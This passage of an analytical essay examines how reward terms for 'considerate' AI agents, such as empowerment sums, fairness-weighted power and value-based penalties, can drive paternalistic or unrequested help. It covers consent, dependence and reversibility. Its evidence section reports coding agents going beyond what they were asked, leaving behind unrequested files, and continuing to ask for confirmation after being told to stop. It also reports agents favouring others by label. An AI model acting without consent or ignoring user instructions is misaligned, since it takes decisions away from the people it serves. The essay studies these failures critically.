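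A sum of empowerments again rewards gains, so the assistant has an incentive to clear the bystander's path unasked, to the detriment of the user it is supposed to serve. A large gain for the user can also still cancel a loss to the bystander. As with value, equal weights are not neutral, and the assistant must also know which actions each bystander can take. The designer could instead penalize only the bystander's losses compared with a default, which Yang and colleagues did not test. This penalty would remove the reward for unrequested favours to the bystander, but it would still miss swaps such as cocoa for soup.

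Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace both the measure and the sum. For every goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would reach it, discounted for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people really behave, so an opportunity that nobody would manage to use counts for little. A person's power is then

power = log₂ Σ C²

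Squaring C favours goals the person can reach reliably. Two goals the person is certain to reach give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 · 0.25) = 0 bits. C never exceeds 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having rewards in the thousands.

The formula −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · power) combines people's power into one total, where ξ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Suppose ξ is 1 and Alice and Bob each have 2 bits of power, which is equivalent to being able to reach each of four goals with certainty. The total is −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If the robot then raises Alice to 5 bits and lowers Bob to 1, the plain sum of their power rises from 4 to 6, but this total falls to 0.91. No gain to Alice could make up for Bob's loss, because Bob's term alone is now ½, as much as both terms added up to before.

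This objective protects Bob much better than adding up empowerments does. Heitzig and Potham argue from simple model situations that an agent with this objective would also follow orders, respect social norms and avoid irreversible changes. They leave experiments to a companion paper.

The total still rises whenever anyone gains power, so the robot still has a motive to give people options they didn't ask for. It also has a motive to take options away from people who have many. If Alice has 5 bits and Bob has 1, moving Alice down to 3 bits and Bob up to 2 raises the total from 0.91 to 1.42. Alice would go from 32 goals she can reach with certainty to 8 so that Bob could go from 2 to 4, and the robot would not have to ask either of them. Heitzig and Potham deliberately chose a strong aversion to inequality because their main worry is that AI will leave people powerless.

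## Consent, learning and dependence

None of the reward terms so far depends on whether the robot asks before it helps. Each one scores only the state of the kitchen afterwards. That state can be the same whether a student agreed to a change, objected to it or never knew about it, so more accurate numbers would not make the reward account for consent.

Suppose a student's value is minus the number of steps they still have to take, as in many of the gridworlds, and that making dinner takes 12 steps. The student's value is then −12 before any cooking starts. If the robot cooks the whole dinner, the student has no steps left and their value rises to 0, the highest possible. It rises by the same amount even if the student enjoys cooking, is practising a dish for a parent's birthday or would have liked a say in what to eat.

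A designer could add some of this to the value function, for instance 20 points for practising the dish, and a ready-made dinner would then count as a loss. Whether the robot asked first is harder to include, because the kitchen looks the same either way. The state would also have to record what the robot proposed and what the student answered.

A one-sided penalty removes the reward for cooking the student's dinner, but it doesn't protect the practice session. If the robot's own job is to cook for the household, doing that job raises the student's value from −12 to 0, so the penalty is zero.

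### Paternalism and unwanted help

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that one person acts paternalistically towards another when

- the act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
- the other has not consented to it, and
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote the other's welfare, interests or values.

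A robot that hides the salt from a student with high blood pressure probably meets all of these conditions. The fence in the garden restricts Bob without his consent, but the agent builds it for Alice's sake, so it isn't paternalistic towards him. A preheated oven or a cooked dinner restricts nobody, since the student can switch the oven off or put the dinner in the fridge. The objection to this kind of unwanted help is waste, annoyance or lost practice.

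Dworkin calls the condition about interference the trickiest. In one of his examples, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and it isn't clear that this limits his liberty or autonomy. The salt raises the same doubt if it belongs to someone else. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that only requires interfering with a person's decision-making. The cooked dinner might then qualify if the student was still deciding what to eat. Lim and Neo make a similar point in the rules for their audits of coding agents. A developer who asks how an agent would fix something is often still deciding whether to fix it, and an agent that goes ahead with the fix takes that decision away.

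Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalists. Weak paternalists interfere only with the means people choose, and only when those means would defeat the people's own ends. Strong paternalists will also overrule the ends. If the student cares more about blood pressure than about taste and misjudges how much salt is in the soup, a weak paternalist could hide the salt. If the student knows the risk and prefers tasty soup, only a strong paternalist could hide it. The ends in the considerate term come from whoever wrote the value function. Designers who give health extra weight because they think students ought to want it make the robot a strong paternalist without changing the rest of the formula.

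### Acting against someone's present choice

Some interference for a person's own good seems right. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to work out when such interference is right. This approach judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. In the paper's model, a person's resources, characteristics and society determine which ways of living are open to them. Each way of living gets a separate score for each of the person's goals, and the model doesn't combine these scores into a single number.

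An interaction is permissible only if it leaves the person able to live above a basic minimum of health, bodily integrity and other central capabilities. For each of the best lives open to them before, it must also leave one that is at least as good on every goal. Under this rule, a better career can't make up for a worse family life unless the person can still choose a life at least as good as before on both. The considerate term adds everything into one total, so a large enough career gain would outweigh the loss to family life.

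London and Heidari separate a person's considered values from passing preferences, and a choice that goes against the person's own values leaves room for justified paternalism. They require that

- the helper knows what the person would choose if well informed,
- the person is missing a fact that would change their choice,
- there is no way to tell them in time, and
- the burden of stepping in doesn't outweigh the risk of leaving them to it.

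In their test case, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one of them, who wants to go uptown, absent-mindedly boards the downtown train. The other drags the traveller off by the hand. The friend knows where the traveller wants to go, the traveller hasn't noticed which train this is, there is no time to explain, and the tug does little harm. Stopping the whole train or injuring the traveller would be out of proportion. If the doors were going to stay open for another minute, the friend should only say "wrong train".

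Hiding the salt fails the test, because the robot can mention the student's blood pressure, and the student probably knows about it already. A considerate term covers part of the test, because it estimates what people want and counts burdens as well as benefits. But it doesn't account for whether the person is missing a fact or whether the robot could have told them. It would therefore reward a robot for pulling a fully informed traveller off a train the robot considered too slow.

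London and Heidari don't recommend building AI systems to act paternalistically. Restricting people is wrong unless something justifies it, and estimates of their values will often be wrong. For example, someone who installs a monitoring device for an older relative may put safety first when the relative cares more about privacy. The safest exceptions are restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that stops its owner from sending emails while drunk.

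### False beliefs about the kitchen

Telling people things can make interference unnecessary, and leaving them uninformed can cause harm. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study how a robot's actions affect people's beliefs. Their robot cooks in a kitchen where utensils start in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. A person who did not see the robot at work comes in afterwards and can't see into closed cupboards.

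The study compared an ordinary robot with two considerate ones. One considerate robot assumes the person can see everything, and the other accounts for what the person has actually observed. The table shows how many points the person loses.

| Situation | Ordinary robot | Considerate, assumes people see everything | Considerate, models what people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
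| B: person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: person needs the dishes and looks in only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: floor is wet, with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food is in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The ordinary robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes people see everything uses the right-hand cupboard, where a person who knew about the change would reach the items in fewer steps. But the person in B still believes the utensils are in the corner and looks there first. The damage is only one point because this person then checks the other cupboard. Someone who looked in only one place would not have found them. The robot that models what people see returns each item to its old place, which lowers its own score by 4 points.

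In D, the two robots that ignore beliefs knock over the warning sign, and the person slips. The third robot walks around the sign. The formula changes only slightly, from V(s′) to V(h, s′), where h is the history of what the person has observed. The same kitchen can then have different values for a student who watched the robot move the pans and one who didn't. The history could also record that the robot asked a question, although the experiments don't use it that way.

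Situation E shows a weakness in the term, which gives the robot no extra credit for warning the person about the expired food. If the cupboard stays open, the person sees the food, eats it and falls ill. The considerate robot takes one step to close the door, which keeps the person safe for now but leaves the food in the kitchen and the person unaware of it. Dworkin counts withholding information that someone has a right to as a clear case of interference.

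Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their term penalizes a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward. If a student wrongly thinks a housemate did the washing-up but loses no expected reward as a result, the term applies no penalty. The researchers also find it hard to represent tasks whose goal is to learn something, such as where an object is. A student's wish to learn a recipe would be similarly hard to represent.

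### Lost practice and growing reliance

People also change over time, which the considerate models leave out. Alamdari and colleagues treat other people's policies as fixed, and Klassen and colleagues wrote those policies by hand. London and Heidari also hold a person's skills fixed during an interaction, though they point out that people acquire skills by practising them.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a beginner needs 12 steps to make dinner, and that each dinner they cook takes one step off the next, down to a minimum of 6. The robot can cook instead, using 8 of its own steps, and both caring coefficients are 1. Under the plain term, the robot cooks for anyone who would need more than 8 steps. A beginner who had cooked five times would need only 7, so the robot would let them cook. But the robot cooks from the first evening, so the beginner never practices and still needs 12 steps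 on every later evening. The term gives the robot no motive to make the beginner dependent, yet the robot keeps helping someone who would soon have managed alone.

A model with fixed behaviour also overestimates the benefit. Over 30 evenings, the robot appears to save the student 30 × 12 = 360 steps. With practice, the student would have needed only 57 steps for the first six dinners and 144 for the other 24, so the real saving is 201. The robot spends 30 × 8 = 240 steps cooking, so help that looks worthwhile in the fixed model takes more steps than it saves. The step count also omits some of the harm, such as the loss of a skill the student wanted and the risk that the robot breaks down on an evening when the student has guests.

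A designer could include the student's skill in the state. Whether the penalty counts missed practice then depends on the reference state. After 30 evenings of help, the student would still need 12 steps to make the next dinner, the same as at the start, so a one-sided penalty measured from the initial state would count no loss. In the default outcome, where the robot doesn't help, practice would have reduced this to 6 steps, so a penalty measured from that outcome would count a loss of 6. To calculate the second penalty, the robot would need to forecast how fast the student learns.

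According to *Who's in Charge?*, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, for example, are not disempowered. London and Heidari point out that once someone depends on a system for things that matter to them, any error in it can do serious harm, and that the same dependence makes it hard to say whether withdrawing the help counts as a loss.

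### Evidence from current assistants

Studies of language models have found all of these problems in some form. None of the studies tested a considerate term, so they show that the problems occur but not that such a term causes them.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, with another model scoring the replies. In the tests on learning, users asked for guidance without the answer. The average score was 33.5%, and a typical reply explained the method and then gave the answer. In the tests on clarifying questions, the requests lacked crucial information. The average was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%, but the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. All of these models have since been replaced, so the figures are weak evidence about current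 ones, but they show that models' tendency not to ask can change. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as targets, since an experienced user may know that a request is vague and prefer a quick answer.

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software. In some conversations, the assistant wrote complete messages to partners or relatives and users sent them unchanged. Some immediately regretted it and felt the words weren't theirs. There were signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, which is probably an understatement, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant. These users had nearly always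 asked for the help, so it wasn't paternalistic, but they still handed over decisions they later wished they had made themselves.

Coding agents are more prone to acting without a request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request on its own initiative. The count excludes cases where developers undid the extra work without objecting. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, up to 79% of runs on system tasks left behind test scripts or drafts that nobody had requested.

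Agents also help one another without being asked. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed five models in situations where another agent was in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help to a struggling peer in 29% of sessions. In a shared computing queue, models sometimes gave up places that their own jobs needed. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also finds that agents often volunteer favours before being asked.

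Some of the behaviour in Cassel and colleagues' study resembles what the help rule would produce. Claude Opus 4.8 stepped into a hostile conversation every time when this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and less often as that number grew. But how much weight it gave to other agents depended on their labels. Claude shared resources with GPT-5.5 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 was labelled as a Claude model, but only 15% of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT. Cassel and colleagues don't claim that concern for the other agent caused any of this behaviour, which could also come from a general habit of helpfulness or an assumption that the agents share a goal.

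### Asking and offering

The obvious remedy is to ask first. Say a student wants some help with probability p and would gain G from it. If they don't want it, they lose L. Answering a question costs them k. Leaving out the robot's own effort, the expected results are

- acting without asking: p · G − (1 − p) · L
- asking, and acting only on a yes: p · G − k
- doing nothing: 0

Asking is better than acting when (1 − p) · L > k. If there is a 10% chance that the help is unwelcome and the student would then lose 10 points, the robot should ask as long as the question itself reduces the score by less than 1 point. A value function that counts only steps sets L to 0 for a cooked dinner, so a robot that uses it never has a reason to ask. The designer must either include the loss from unwanted help or require the question by a separate rule. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a similar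 choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. It treats silence as valuable in its own right, which makes sense because an agent that waits can usually still help later.

Questions use up attention, and people who are asked too many stop reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than other developers. Some people don't want the questions at all, and Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to.

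Consent can also cover less than the robot assumes. A student who agrees to some tidying may not expect the robot to move the spices to another cupboard. People can also consent only for themselves, so Alice can agree to a fence, but not on Bob's behalf.

An assistant can instead offer help and leave the next move to the person. A coding agent could describe a change without making it, and a robot could mention that it has time to cook. An offer demands less of the person than a question if they can ignore it, but it still interrupts. One player in *Oops, Not Now* complained that PEARL gave advice while he was placing a piece, and another that it commented on every update before they had finished. An offer that contains the answer also takes away the person's chance to work the problem out, and one player said that PEARL gave the answer before anyone asked for it. An offer such as "I have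 a hint if you want one" doesn't give the answer away, and the assistant can wait to make it until the player pauses.

### Undoing changes and learning from feedback

When asking is impractical, the agent can at least keep its help reversible. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, and more than half of the answers called for clear limits, visible actions or changes that people can undo. To keep its help reversible, the agent has to save copies, record what it did and avoid faster methods whose effects can't be undone.

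Reversible help leaves the person helped to notice the change, judge it and undo it. A student who can't see into a closed cupboard doesn't know that there is anything to put back. Some help can't be undone, such as a message that someone has already read. Even when a file can be restored, its owner doesn't get back the time spent finding out what happened to it. In 90.5% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' study, developers lost effort and trust but their systems weren't irreversibly damaged.

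An agent that learns which changes people accept needs to ask fewer questions and make fewer repairs. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that pushes a box across a room and doesn't know that this will dirty a rug. It learns a penalty for such effects from people's approval, corrections or demonstrations, and then plans a new route. A setting called slack limits how much worse the agent may do its own task to avoid these effects. The limit is useful because the owner might prefer some dirt on the rug to a route that takes ten times as long.

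This method requires both the slack and people's time to give feedback. It can fail if the feedback covers an unrepresentative sample of situations. It also assumes that side effects show up immediately, which is true of a dirty rug but not of a student's failure to learn to cook.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that combines learning with asking. The agent assumes it may not change anything it is unsure about. If it can't do its task under that assumption, it asks which things it may change, choosing the questions that matter most. A kitchen robot of this kind would never rearrange the spices as a favour, or offer to, because cooking doesn't require it.

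Learning from approval has another problem when the harm is slow or hard to see. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs of having already acted against their own values, often with open regret. A student who comes home to a cooked dinner will probably also approve. The designer could ask again months later, once the student has had to cook without the robot, but that feedback would come only after the robot had cooked many dinners.
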